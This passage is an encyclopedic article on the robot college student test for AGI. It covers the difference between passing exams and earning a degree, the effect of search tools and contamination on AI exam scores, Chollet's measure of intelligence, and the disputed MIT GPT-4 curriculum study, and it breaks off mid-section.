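# The robot college student test: university examinations as a measure of AI capability, and whether search tools discount a pass

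## What the robot college student test asks

The robot college student test is a criterion for recognising artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI in the early 2000s, proposed the test in 2012. A machine passes the test by enrolling at a university, taking classes as human students do and earning a degree. Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, now pass many university examinations without enrolling, and people disagree about how far this goes towards meeting Goertzel's criterion.

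Several definitions of AGI use an educated person as the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for instance, requires an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". A university degree is a common way to certify that a person is well educated, so it is a natural candidate for a test.

### Goertzel's wording

Luke Muehlhauser quoted Goertzel's proposal in *What is AGI?*, a 2013 article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Goertzel would say that people had created an AGI once a robot could earn a degree from an ordinary university, after enrolling there and attending its classes "in the same way as humans". Muehlhauser marks an omission just before the words "artificial general intelligence", so the quotation may leave out a qualification.

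This wording does not mention examinations. They are relevant only because universities use them, along with coursework, laboratory sessions and seminars, to decide who gets a degree. The wording does not mention reference material either. A robot that takes classes "in the same way as humans" could presumably use a library or a search engine wherever the university lets its human students do so, but not elsewhere.

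Goertzel returned to the idea in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), a survey of the field. He gives a robot that can graduate from elementary school or university as an example of a fairly straightforward measure of human-level AGI, alongside the Turing test. He considers measures of partial progress "more controversial and problematic". A machine that has passed some examinations but has no degree is a case of partial progress, and the graduation test doesn't measure how far such a machine has got.

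*Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), a blog post on AGI tests, lists an online form of the test separately from the physical one. In the online form, called the "On-Line Student Test", an AGI takes an online course as though it were an ordinary student. The robot college student test involves enrolling and taking classes like any other student. The online test is much less demanding because it requires no body and only one course.

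A roadmap that Goertzel wrote with eleven other researchers, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), gives a fuller account of what taking classes might involve. It describes a "virtual school student", an AI system that joins a real high school class through a virtual-reality interface and appears on a large screen as an avatar, beside simple avatars of the teacher and the pupils. The system does not have to see, hear or walk. Monitoring equipment, or hidden staff if necessary, would turn what happens in the room into symbols, and the system would receive the textbook in electronic form.

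The test requires the system to learn. In one example task, it starts with a few basic concepts, such as a number, a variable and a function, and has to work through a textbook's problems, from simple to advanced, using the techniques the textbook teaches. Assessors would look at how it approaches problems as well as whether it solves them. They would also survey the pupils about its social behaviour, and might measure whether its presence changed how well the pupils learned. A final examination could measure little of this. For example, a system that already knew the whole syllabus on the first day might get full marks without showing any progress.

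### Its place among other tests

Muehlhauser listed the student test as one of four operational definitions of AGI, in order of "apparent" difficulty. The easiest was the Turing test, in the version for the $100,000 Loebner Prize, where a program had to convince half the judges it was human during a 30-minute free conversation that included sound and images. The coffee test came next, then the student test, and Nils Nilsson's employment test was the hardest. Muehlhauser qualified the positions of the two middle tests with "probably" and gave no argument for the order.

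In the coffee test, a robot goes into an ordinary American house and works out how to make coffee. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, doubted in 2007 that any robot would ever manage this, and Adams and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure. The robot knocks, explains itself to a householder who has no connection with the developers, finds the kitchen and the supplies, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Adams and colleagues think that most ten-year-olds could do this reliably after a little practice. They value the test because cheating would be so hard. Even with a list of every coffee machine on the market, the robot would still have to work out how to move in a particular kitchen.

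Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed a more demanding employment test, which requires AI programs to have at least the potential to automate economically important jobs completely. The roadmap treats coffee-making as a special case of this test. Nilsson wanted general-purpose, "educable" systems that people could teach any of thousands of jobs, and he opposed building a special-purpose system for each one. This emphasis on teachability brings his view close to Goertzel's.

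Muehlhauser preferred the employment test, the most demanding definition on his list. To make it workable, he suggested a standard list of jobs with a vocational examination for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. The employment test would therefore also consist of examinations. He conceded that this was a little unfair, since probably no human could pass the examinations for a long list of jobs.

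### Examination, course and degree

Discussions of the student test often fail to distinguish between passing an examination, passing a course and earning a degree. Passing an examination means answering a fixed set of questions well enough on one occasion. A course normally runs for weeks and adds assignments, deadlines and often practical work or discussion. A degree combines many courses under rules about which ones count, which are compulsory and what average the student must keep.

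An AI system can pass a course's examinations and still be unable to pass the course. *Can ChatGPT pass a physics degree?* (2024) describes a physics module in which students must pass the mathematics and laboratory halves separately. The mathematics half consists of take-home assignments worth 11% of the mark and three papers under examination conditions worth 13% each. The laboratory half is mostly measurement, handling instruments and experiments. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, could have earned full marks in every mathematics paper and still failed the module, because it couldn't take readings in a laboratory. The paper attributes this to ChatGPT being "not yet autonomous" in the winter of 2023–24. Developers have since built agents, models that take many steps on their own with tools such as a browser. An agent can in principle log in to a course site and hand in work, but browser access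 doesn't let it operate instruments on a laboratory bench.

*Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?* (2023) put ChatGPT's overall grade in a standard introductory lecture-course series at 1.5, which was enough for course credit but below the 2.0 average required to graduate. The study estimates that ChatGPT would have reached 2.0 with better arithmetic, and so could have graduated if it did as well in all its other courses, which is a large assumption.

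Some courses consist almost entirely of gradable text, and in these the three achievements are closer together. In *When AI can pass all online courses at all universities*, Robbins claims that AI can already pass all the general-education courses that American states require, which have fixed content. Even if this is true, the claim concerns a particular way of teaching and would not extend to the physics module with its compulsory laboratory.

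In the autumn of 2017, well before language models became widely used, a humanoid robot called Bina48 took a 16-week course in the philosophy of love with 31 human classmates at Notre Dame de Namur University in California. Axios' *This robot went to college* (2017) called it apparently the world's first robot college student. According to MediaPost's *Robot Completes College Course (It Passed)*, Bina48 completed all the assignments, joined class discussions over Skype and took part in the formal examination. Outwardly, this is closer to Goertzel's wording than any examination score is. But it was only one course, and its teacher had also worked with the developers to prepare the robot, which is not how universities usually assess students. Hardly anyone took the result as a sign of general intelligence.

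Headlines and summaries tend to treat passing examinations as equivalent to earning a degree. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024) has a degree in its title, but it reports scores on sets of questions from individual courses, with 12 questions for one biology course and 223 for one in computer science. The same shift appears in Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence*, where many readers meet the test. In July 2022 its entry for the student test gave only the requirement that a machine enrol, take and pass the same classes as humans, and obtain a degree. By May 2024 Wikipedia's editors had added: "LLMs can now pass university degree-level exams without even attending the classes." (LLMs are large language models.) The word "even" presents the missing attendance as an extra feat, but in Goertzel's wording, attending the classes is part of what the machine has to do.

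Muehlhauser's ranking also looks wrong, but only if an examination pass counts as the student test. He had thought the coffee test was the easier of the two, yet the same version of the article listed it as not yet completed. A robot that attended a physical university would need many of the abilities the coffee test requires, such as finding its way around an unfamiliar building, before it sat its first exam.

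### Answering with and without a search tool

A language model can reach an answer by two routes, which an invented pharmacology exam question can illustrate. *A patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, starts taking the antifungal drug fluconazole. What happens to the effect of the warfarin, and why?* The expected answer is that the effect grows stronger and the risk of bleeding rises, because fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9, a liver enzyme that breaks down warfarin.

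On the first route, the model has only its stored knowledge, which is what it can produce from its trained parameters. Software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers of arithmetic that use the parameters, often billions of values already fixed by training. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Many recent models produce working before the answer by the same process.

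The model answers without consulting a textbook. During training it processed many passages that mentioned warfarin, fluconazole and CYP2C9 together, and each one shifted its parameters slightly, so "CYP2C9" is now a likely continuation of the question. If such passages were rare, the model may name the wrong enzyme in an equally fluent sentence.

The second route adds retrieval, which means fetching outside text and using it to answer. With a search tool, the model itself can query the web or a collection of documents. It begins as before, but first produces a query, perhaps "fluconazole warfarin interaction mechanism", in a format that a separate program recognises. That program sends the query to a search engine and adds the results to the text the model is processing. The model may then request one of the pages, and the program adds its contents too. The model then generates its answer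 from the question and the page. If the page names the enzyme, the model can take the name from there. It can also search again, or answer without searching.

Let *q* be the question, *a* an answer, *d* the retrieved text and θ the model's parameters. Without search, the model draws its answer from the probabilities *p*(*a* | *q*, θ), and with search it draws from *p*(*a* | *q*, *d*, θ). The parameters are the same in both expressions, so a model that searches still uses its stored knowledge to write the query, choose a page and interpret it. A model that had learned no pharmacology might search for the wrong thing or copy a sentence about a different antifungal. Search can also introduce errors, because a page can be wrong, or correct only for a different case.

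In a closed-book examination, the examinee, human or machine, may consult nothing. For a model, this means switching off its search tool and giving it no documents. An open-book examination allows outside material, and what it tests depends greatly on whether that material is one textbook, a student's own notes or the whole web. The search gain is an examinee's score with search minus its score without search, on the same or equivalent questions. A model that scored 70% closed-book and 82% with web search would have a search gain of 12 percentage points. The gain can be negative if the pages it finds are misleading.

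### Two kinds of contamination

A model can also score highly because the text it was trained on included the examination's questions or answers, which is called training contamination. Suppose a student posted the warfarin question online with its marking scheme, and a developer later collected the page as training text. The model might then reproduce the marking scheme, and a correct answer would be little evidence of how it would do on a new question. Closed-book conditions do not prevent this, because the contamination happens before the examination begins.

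Search-time contamination happens when the model finds the examination's own questions or answers on the web during the test. A query that repeats the wording of the question might bring up that student's page. Finding a textbook's account of how the two drugs interact is ordinary open-book work, but finding the marking scheme is contamination. A worked example that differs only in the name of the antifungal falls somewhere in between, and an examiner has to decide whether it counts as contamination.

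Switching off search prevents search-time contamination but not training contamination. Questions written after the model's training ended cannot have been in its training text, but if the university publishes them before the test, the model can still find them by searching. Only questions that stay unpublished until the test is over guard against both kinds of contamination.

A subtler weakness of published tests is that developers see the scores and keep the changes that raise them. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* argues that AI teams are then tuning their models to published test sets, at least indirectly, even when no question has leaked. It proposes that judges devise tasks that neither the AI nor a human examinee sees in advance.

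### The two disputes

One dispute is about construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. People who accept Goertzel's criterion hold that a degree takes such varied work that only a general intelligence could earn one. Critics reply that examinations, at least, mostly reward stored knowledge, and a language model has more of that than any student could.

AI researchers have misjudged a test of this sort before. Muehlhauser recalls that Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. But they cautioned that there might be a trick to chess, as effective as the wheel and as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg. Machines went on to beat the best human players, but this measured only their skill at chess. Some fifteen years later, Muehlhauser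 still thought AGI was several decades away. Whether a university examination is the same kind of test depends on how much of it a machine can do by a comparable trick.

The other dispute is whether a pass should count for less if the model used search. On one view, a model that looks up the enzyme has shown less than one that names it unaided, much as a student with an open textbook has shown less than one without. On the opposing view, universities also teach students to find a source, judge it and apply it to the patient in the question, so a test that forbids search leaves out some of the ability it set out to measure. The disagreement is partly empirical, since a large gain from search would mean something different from a small one. It also depends on whether the examiner wants to measure what the examinee knows or what it can do with access to sources.

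## The view that earning a degree would show general intelligence

The case for Goertzel's criterion rests on features of a degree that a single examination lacks. A student spends three or four years on perhaps thirty courses, most of which cover new material, and different people teach and mark them. The student has to keep learning as the subjects and teachers change, without anyone redesigning the student's mind between courses.

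This breadth makes a degree hard to earn with a collection of specialized programs. Muehlhauser, writing for MIRI, imagined a "Kludge AI" that combined the best programs for many narrow tasks. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most, and it might be unable to apply what it learned in one field to another. Such a system could get high marks in a few courses, but a degree also has compulsory courses, and the university may add a new course the next year that the system's programmers haven't prepared it for.

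Lecturers also have little stake in AI. They set and mark work to find out what their students can do, whereas a company that designs a benchmark for its own model can choose tasks the model does well. *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011), published a year before the wording that Muehlhauser quoted, described the robot college student test as passing university while "being judged exactly the same way a human student would". A machine's marks would also be easy to understand, because so many people take degrees and anyone could compare its marks with those of its classmates.

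Some of these advantages depend on the degree. American universities usually require courses outside a student's main subject, but a mathematics degree in England may include almost nothing except mathematics. Either degree would satisfy the test as Goertzel worded it.

Comparing a machine's results with those of human students is also less informative than it looks. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that people who design tests for humans assume that everyone taking them has the basic features of human intelligence. A person who can write a good essay on contract law can almost certainly also follow directions to a lecture hall, so law examiners don't test for that. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing humanity's last exam* (2026) makes the same point about the bar exam, where a good score is a reasonable sign that a human will make a competent lawyer, but not that a language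 model will. This is less of a problem for a full degree than for an examination, because students need many untested abilities to complete several years of study.

A more serious weakness of the argument from learning is that universities certify what students can do at the end of a course and seldom measure how much of it they learned there. This hardly matters for human students, since few arrive already knowing the syllabus. A language model, however, may have processed the set textbook and several rival ones during training. Its degree would be evidence of learning only where the material was new to it, for instance in a seminar on research from the same year.

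In the comments on the 2011 post, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore suggested that a system should have to show a history of acquiring its skills as well as the finished skills. A university transcript is a rough version of such a history. Goertzel called the approach sensible but thought developers could cheat by building in the final ability and programming the system to reveal it step by step.

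### A degree against the requirements for AGI

Laird and Wray (2010), in *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI*, set out eight characteristics of environments, tasks and agents that matter for human-level intelligence. From these they derived twelve requirements for an agent's design, which they considered necessary but probably not sufficient. Adams and colleagues adopted both lists with small changes, because a test with all eight characteristics should exclude most narrow AI systems at the outset. However, they thought the lists were most likely neither necessary nor sufficient.

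Their roadmap applies the lists, fairly leniently, to a grade-school reading curriculum, but not to a university degree. A storybook doesn't change, but the system has to reason about the changing environment in the story. The tasks are fixed but new to the system when it reaches them. Other agents matter only if the curriculum includes group exercises. On a similar reading, a degree at a physical university has nearly all the characteristics, though its written exam papers have few of them.

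| Characteristic | Full degree | Written papers alone |
|---|---|---|
| C1: complex environment with diverse, interacting objects | Yes: laboratories, libraries, course websites | Hardly: a page of questions |
| C2: dynamic and open environment | Yes: equipment fails, lecturers change their plans | No: the questions stay the same throughout |
| C3: relevant regularities at several time scales | Yes: an hour's seminar, a term's project, first-year mathematics that matters in the third year | Hardly: a few hours |
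| C4: other agents affect performance | Yes: project partners, tutors, markers | Only through the marker |
| C5: complex, diverse and novel tasks | Yes, though some courses change little from year to year | Complex and diverse, but often close to past papers |
| C6: complex and limited interaction between agent, environment and tasks | Yes: a tutor's comments come once and affect later work | No: the examinee writes and gets nothing back |
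| C7: limited computational resources | Partly: deadlines limit time but not computing power | Partly, for the same reason |
| C8: long-term, continual existence | Yes: several years | No: a model can start afresh for every question |

An online degree falls between the two columns. It keeps the deadlines, feedback and long duration, but limits the environment to what appears on a screen.

The twelve requirements, numbered R0 to R11, concern the agent itself. Written exams exercise several of them well. An examinee needs large bodies of diverse knowledge (R3) at different levels of generality (R4). It also has to reason about patients, treaties or planets it cannot currently perceive, which requires "beliefs independent of current perception" (R6). R9 covers both bounded and unbounded deliberation. A three-hour exam requires the bounded kind, while the unbounded kind is more typical of a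 dissertation.

Exam papers barely test some of the other kinds of knowledge. Hierarchical control knowledge (R7) lets a student divide a year's project into stages and replan when an experiment fails. Metacognitive knowledge (R8), or knowledge about one's own thinking, lets a student notice that a lecture made no sense and go to see the tutor. Some modality-specific knowledge (R2), such as how a solution looks just before it changes colour, is used in the laboratory.

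Under R0, an agent may change its own structure to take on a new task, even dramatically, but people may not reprogram it. Adams and colleagues give the example of Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. People would have had to reprogram much of Watson to use its technology in insurance or a call centre. Adams and colleagues compare this to operating on a person's brain before each new kind of task. An examination result cannot rule out such changes, because a developer could retrain the model between one exam and the next. A degree would rule them out only if the test required the same system to enrol and graduate, because developers now replace their models within months.

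The last two requirements are diverse, comprehensive learning (R10) and incremental, online learning (R11), which means learning piece by piece while at work. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so a lecture on Monday does not change them. An agent can instead write notes to a file and reread them before Thursday's assignment, but whether this satisfies R11 is debatable. Notes record facts well, but a student also picks up skills that are hard to write down, such as a sense of which method of integration to try first. A degree would be a practical test of whether notes are enough, since an agent with inadequate notes would do badly in courses that build on earlier ones.

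The roadmap's school scenario supports the same conclusion. Adams and colleagues did not require the system to see or walk, but they did require it to make academic progress at the level of a human student, understand human minds, and understand and use the social relations of the classroom.

Laird and Wray warned, in a passage that Adams and colleagues quote, that it may not be possible to extend a design that meets some of the requirements to the others without losing what it had.

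### Why partial success is hard to interpret

In his 2014 survey, Goertzel called graduation a fairly straightforward measure, by which he presumably meant that it is easy to state. Researchers disagree about whether the Turing test or the student test is the better goal, but they broadly agree that goals of this kind make sense, as Goertzel and Wigmore wrote in 2011. They do not agree on how to tell when a system is 25% or 50% of the way to such a goal.

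Goertzel and Wigmore offered an explanation they called "tricky cognitive synergy". If human-level intelligence needs ten components that work closely together, a system with all ten would be a general intelligence, one with eight would be badly impaired, and one with six or seven could do hardly anything. For any particular task, some much simpler program may also do better than six of the ten components could. This is plausible because a component that has to cooperate with nine others is harder to build than one that works alone.

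If both suppositions hold, a narrow program will beat a half-built general intelligence on every intermediate test. Scores on these tests would then be poor evidence of either progress or failure. Goertzel and Wigmore stressed that they had proved nothing and that the ten components were only an illustration.

The argument applies to a system that passes only the examinations. The full student test demands many abilities at once, so it counts as a test of completed general intelligence. Without attendance, laboratories, group work and years of continuous study, it becomes an intermediate test. It then resembles one that Goertzel and Wigmore listed as open to gaming, in which a system works through the elementary school reading curriculum and answers questions about the books. On their hypothesis, the first system to pass the written examinations would probably be simpler than a general intelligence,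 and its success would not necessarily mean that a system could soon complete the rest of the degree.

Language models fit this hypothesis only partly. In 2011 the obvious way to game a test was to design a system for it, but a language model answers exam papers in law, physics and medicine with the same parameters. Russell Wallace, a commenter on the post, argued that the only fairly reliable measure of progress would be a compound test of many different tasks. Examinations across a whole university come close to that. In the same discussion, Goertzel objected to compound tests because the ranking of systems would depend on how the tester weighted the tasks. A university fixes the weights through course credits, but it chose them for human students.

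The hypothesis is also convenient for people who build AGI systems, because it gives them an excuse for poor results along the way. Goertzel and Wigmore anticipated this suspicion and said they would celebrate if anyone found a compelling measure of partial progress.

Goertzel also co-wrote a more optimistic account with Adams and other colleagues. They listed 14 areas of human competence, including memory, reasoning, communication, planning, emotion and social interaction. They suggested that if a system did well on tasks covering 25% of these areas, in several of their scenarios, this could reasonably be called interesting progress. At 50% the progress would be very substantial, and at 90% the system would be almost there. They offered this as a qualitative guide and saw no obvious way to make it precise.

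Written exams draw mainly on memory, reasoning, verbal communication and quantitative skill, which are four of the 14 areas on the list. Even that count is generous, because the list's memory area includes memory of personal experience and its communication area includes gesture. By this standard, a machine that passed every written exam at a university would have made interesting progress but would still be far from general intelligence.

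Other researchers have continued to look for ways to measure general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* presents a quantifiable framework that uses a well-educated adult as the standard, and Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a cognitive framework.

### Goertzel's later verdict on language models

Goertzel does not regard language models as AGI, although they have been passing university examinations since at least 2023. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), he argued that improving language models step by step was not a viable route to human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power. He thought they might form a significant part of an AGI that also used other methods.

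Goertzel's main reason was that language models are "closed-scope" systems. A traditional narrow AI, such as a chess program, handles one kind of task. A language model handles a vast range, and he thought it looked general because that range is broad compared with any individual's mind. But he argued that the range is limited to tasks people have already demonstrated somewhere on the internet. Humans keep going beyond what they have recorded, and much of what is online today would have baffled everyone a century ago.

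This explains why he could dismiss examination passes, but it is also a problem for his own test. The undergraduate syllabus is among the best-documented material on the internet, with lecture notes, past papers and model answers for most standard courses, so much of the written work for a degree falls within the closed scope. If Goertzel was right in 2023, a system could do that work without being generally intelligent, and the student test would have to rely on its other parts, such as laboratories, discussion and unfamiliar practical problems. An online degree in a well-documented subject might not be enough. A doctorate would fit his account better, because a thesis has to contain something new.

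Goertzel (2026), in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, wrote of AGI in January that "we're not there yet". He complained that AI assistants were forgetful and lacked a long-term memory that builds up an understanding of the user's goals. A student needs something similar from one term to the next. He also played down AI's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, because contest problems "are designed to be solved". Examination questions are also designed to be solved. He expected AI to contribute to longstanding unsolved mathematics problems in 2026, so he evidently did not think that original results alone would amount to AGI. In an interview with the podcast host Liron Shapira, he predicted that AGI would arrive in 2029.

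Others think artificial general intelligence (AGI) has already arrived. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego reports that four academics there, from the humanities, social sciences and data science, argued this in a comment article in *Nature*. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too.

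The AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, responded within days. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objects that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and it assesses Astra against tests that researchers have proposed. One of these is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Written examinations don't test the ability to learn an unfamiliar environment, so these scores bear on Goertzel's criterion more directly than another examination pass would. However, they come from short tasks on a computer, while a degree takes years.

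### Degrees and jobs as yardsticks

Nilsson and Muehlhauser would accept that a degree shows more than an examination does, but they preferred to look at paid work. Employers use degrees to predict how well people will work, so it seems more direct to look at the work itself. The jobs listed in Nilsson's lecture slides give some idea of the range he had in mind for his employment test: convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and roofer's helper. An accounting degree is somewhat relevant to the financial examiner's job, but has almost no bearing on the cleaner's or the roofer's helper's. Adams and colleagues also made Nilsson's goal the end point of their roadmap, with the school scenario as a step towards it.

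The main reply is that the degree test is easier to run. A university already has a syllabus, deadlines, markers, an appeals procedure and a class of human students. Anyone running the employment test would have to choose the jobs, find willing employers and decide what counts as good work in each job. Universities differ in what they teach and how strictly they mark, but they probably vary less than employers do. A single enrolment also costs far less to arrange than trials in hundreds of occupations.

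Writing for MIRI, Muehlhauser proposed vocational examinations as a way to make the employment test cheaper. He worried that they were unfair, but partly answered this by arguing that many unusually skilled people could perhaps pass nearly all of them given a lifetime to train for each. He thought an AGI that needed no sleep and had near-perfect memory should be able to train much faster.

Jobs also change in response to the technology the test is meant to assess. Davis notes that a new technology often transforms a whole process rather than simply taking over what people did before. Nilsson asked only whether machines could do today's jobs, partly because he expected many of those jobs to disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips had. University courses change too, but a first course in calculus covers much the same material from one decade to the next.

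The employment test may not be the harder one. Goertzel conceded in 2023 that a language model with somewhat better grounding in reality and suitable equipment for acting on the world could come quite close to matching human capabilities by Nilsson's criterion. Most paid work consists of tasks that people have done and described many times, so it may lie inside the closed scope, like undergraduate essays.

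The test proposed in *How to test for artificial general intelligence* combines elements of both yardsticks. The examinee trains for a job and then does it. This tests learning more directly than a degree does, because the judge chooses the job and can see how the examinee uses the training. It also takes several days rather than years. But each judge designs a different task, so the test would lack the common syllabus and large human comparison group that make a degree comparatively easy to interpret.

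## The view that examinations reward stored knowledge

A university examination asks perhaps twenty questions about a course that covered hundreds of points. Examiners infer from the answers that the examinee would do about as well on the rest of the syllabus. They usually also infer something broader, such as that someone who passes organic chemistry can reason about chemicals the course never mentioned. Critics of examinations as a measure of AI accept these inferences for people but not for language models, even when the examination is closed-book.

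### What an examination samples

An examination samples only part of a syllabus, so any examinee's score contains some error. Someone who could answer 70% of the questions on a syllabus will typically score between 60% and 80% on a paper of 20 questions drawn at random. A longer paper reduces this error but does little to support the inference from mastery of the syllabus to a wider ability, because that inference depends on the limits of human memory and practice.

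Few students could memorise a thousand worked integrals, so a student who solves an unfamiliar integral has almost certainly learned some general methods and how to choose between them. These will also be useful in physics. A student might practise on ten past papers, whereas a language model's training text may include thousands of worked integrals, along with marking schemes and examiners' comments. The model's correct answer could come from a general method, a close match to stored examples or a mixture of the two, and it would get the same mark in each case.

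This doesn't show that models only memorise. A model's parameters can't hold all of its training text word for word, so training favours patterns that cover many examples. But an examination mark is poor evidence of how general those patterns are.

Satoshi Kurihara, a Keio University professor who heads the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, raised a related objection in April 2026, after ChatGPT outscored the best human applicants on the entrance examinations for the universities of Tokyo and Kyoto. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT passes Japan top universities' entrance exams with highest scores* (2026) reports his argument that people and machines do not belong in the same contest, because AI is so good at absorbing huge amounts of existing data. An entrance examination ranks applicants who have had roughly similar amounts of time to learn, and a system that has processed far more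 text than they have doesn't fit into that ranking.

Kurihara's argument is about the comparison with humans and does not imply that ChatGPT's answers were bad. It also does not require the model to have stored the answers, which is unlikely if the questions were new that year. The model could still have benefited from decades of similar questions.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, gave this kind of objection a theoretical basis. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, rather than its skill at a task. Chollet contrasts two older views of AI. In 1968, Marvin Minsky defined the field as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. The other view, which Chollet associates with John McCarthy, is that machines should do tasks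 they have never seen and nobody has prepared them for. Passing an examination satisfies Minsky's definition, but it satisfies McCarthy's only if the questions were sufficiently new to the machine.

Skill depends heavily on prior knowledge and experience. Chollet argues that developers with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build in knowledge, can give a system as much skill at a task as they like. The system's score then does not show how well it generalises to situations unlike those it has already met.

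Chollet's main example is chess. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn many other things. A chess program can reach the same level without this ability, because the intelligence involved was that of the researchers who wrote it. Some people accuse critics of changing the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. Chollet replies that this accusation confuses the process of intelligence with one of its products.

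He concludes that skill at a single task can never demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks. A degree of the kind Goertzel described comes fairly close to this exception because the student has to learn one subject after another, but a final examination does not, because the examiner sees only the finished skill.

Chollet states his definition formally with algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) summarises the definition as the speed of skill acquisition divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the system needed. For a single task that a system has learned to a given standard, a simplified version is:

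efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test departs from what the system has already encountered. Priors are what the system had before it started learning the task, and experience is what it encountered while learning. The full definition also accounts for the level of skill and averages over a range of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope.

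Suppose a student and a model both score 80% on a statistics paper, the student after working through 200 problems and the model after processing 200,000. If the other quantities are equal and small enough to ignore, the student is a thousand times as efficient as the model. The real gap might be larger, because a paper that closely resembles the model's training text has a low generalisation difficulty for the model. If the lecturer then invented a new statistical procedure, gave each five worked examples and tested them again, the second test would be much better evidence of efficiency, because neither could have practised the procedure beforehand.

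Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly in practice. A fair comparison would also have to count a person's priors, including whatever evolution has built into the brain. Chollet therefore designed a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), around a small set of priors meant to resemble those of humans. Its image puzzles require little acquired knowledge. *The IQ Test That AI Can't Pass* (January 2024) contrasted language models' remarkable scores on academic and professional examinations with their results on ARC, where every AI method known to have been tried had failed. This contrast was good evidence for Chollet's view at the time, but it is much weaker evidence now that GPT-6 Astra has scored well on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the same series.

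His definition has also drawn criticism. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning shows intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that a system can't easily meet Chollet's standard by accumulating training data, but warns that a benchmark built around one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) supports the definition, observing that people more often call children gifted for learning fast than for being "walking encyclopedias", though universities give degrees to both kinds of student.

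### How contamination raises a score

Chollet's argument applies even if a model has never met the examination's questions. Training contamination is a more specific problem, and its effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let *s* be the share of new questions that the model answers correctly, *c* the share of the examination's questions that were in its training text, and *m* the share of those that it answers correctly. Its score is then:

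(1 − *c*)*s* + *cm*

Contamination inflates a model's score by *c*(*m* − *s*), where *c* is the contaminated share of the exam, *m* is the model's score on contaminated questions and *s* is its score on new ones. If 30% of the exam is contaminated, a model that gets 60% of new questions and 95% of contaminated ones right will score 70.5%, which is 10.5 percentage points too high. The same contamination would add less to the score of a stronger model, which would have answered more of those questions correctly anyway.

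The size of the effect depends on what the training text contained. A question copied with its worked solution onto dozens of websites is likely to help the model more than one that appeared once without an answer. A translated or reworded copy can help too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) names test-set contamination as a source of distortion in benchmark scores.

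Developers can look for contamination by searching the training text for long strings of words that also appear in the examination. This finds exact copies but misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders usually can't do it because most AI companies keep their training text private. An outsider can instead give the model the first half of a question and see whether it completes it word for word. If it does, and the wording is distinctive, that is strong evidence that the model processed the question during training. A failure to complete the question proves little, because the model may have stored the answer without the exact wording.

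Another method is to change details that should not affect the difficulty. If a model solves a well-known mechanics problem about a 5 kg block but often fails when the block weighs 7 kg, it has probably stored the answer or a narrow pattern. Researchers can also compare scores on exams from before and after the model's training ended. A sharp fall suggests contamination, but the later exams may simply be harder, so the comparison works best if human students have taken both sets.

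### The withdrawn MIT curriculum paper

An episode from 2023 shows how answers can also leak into an examination through the testing procedure. Zhang, Florin and colleagues claimed in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (2023) that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, could meet the requirements for any major in mathematics or in electrical engineering and computer science (EECS) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They collected 4,550 questions and solutions from problem sets, midterms and final examinations in 30 courses. Sixteen of the questions came from an algebra seminar, although seminar students normally also have to present and discuss the material.

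The headline result came from a random test set of 288 questions without images. GPT-4 scored 90% when given only the question. Its reported score rose to 93% when the prompt also included similar questions with their solutions (few-shot prompting), then to 95% when it was asked to reason step by step, and to 97% when it was asked to criticise and revise its answers. Prompting it to answer as various experts raised the score to 100%.

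Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, three MIT students about to enter their final year, examined the data and the code. In *What follows is a critical analysis*, they compared GPT-4 in this experiment to a student "fed the answers to a test right before taking it". A Chinese account of their critique, 新智元's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑* (2023), gives the details and reproduces the code.

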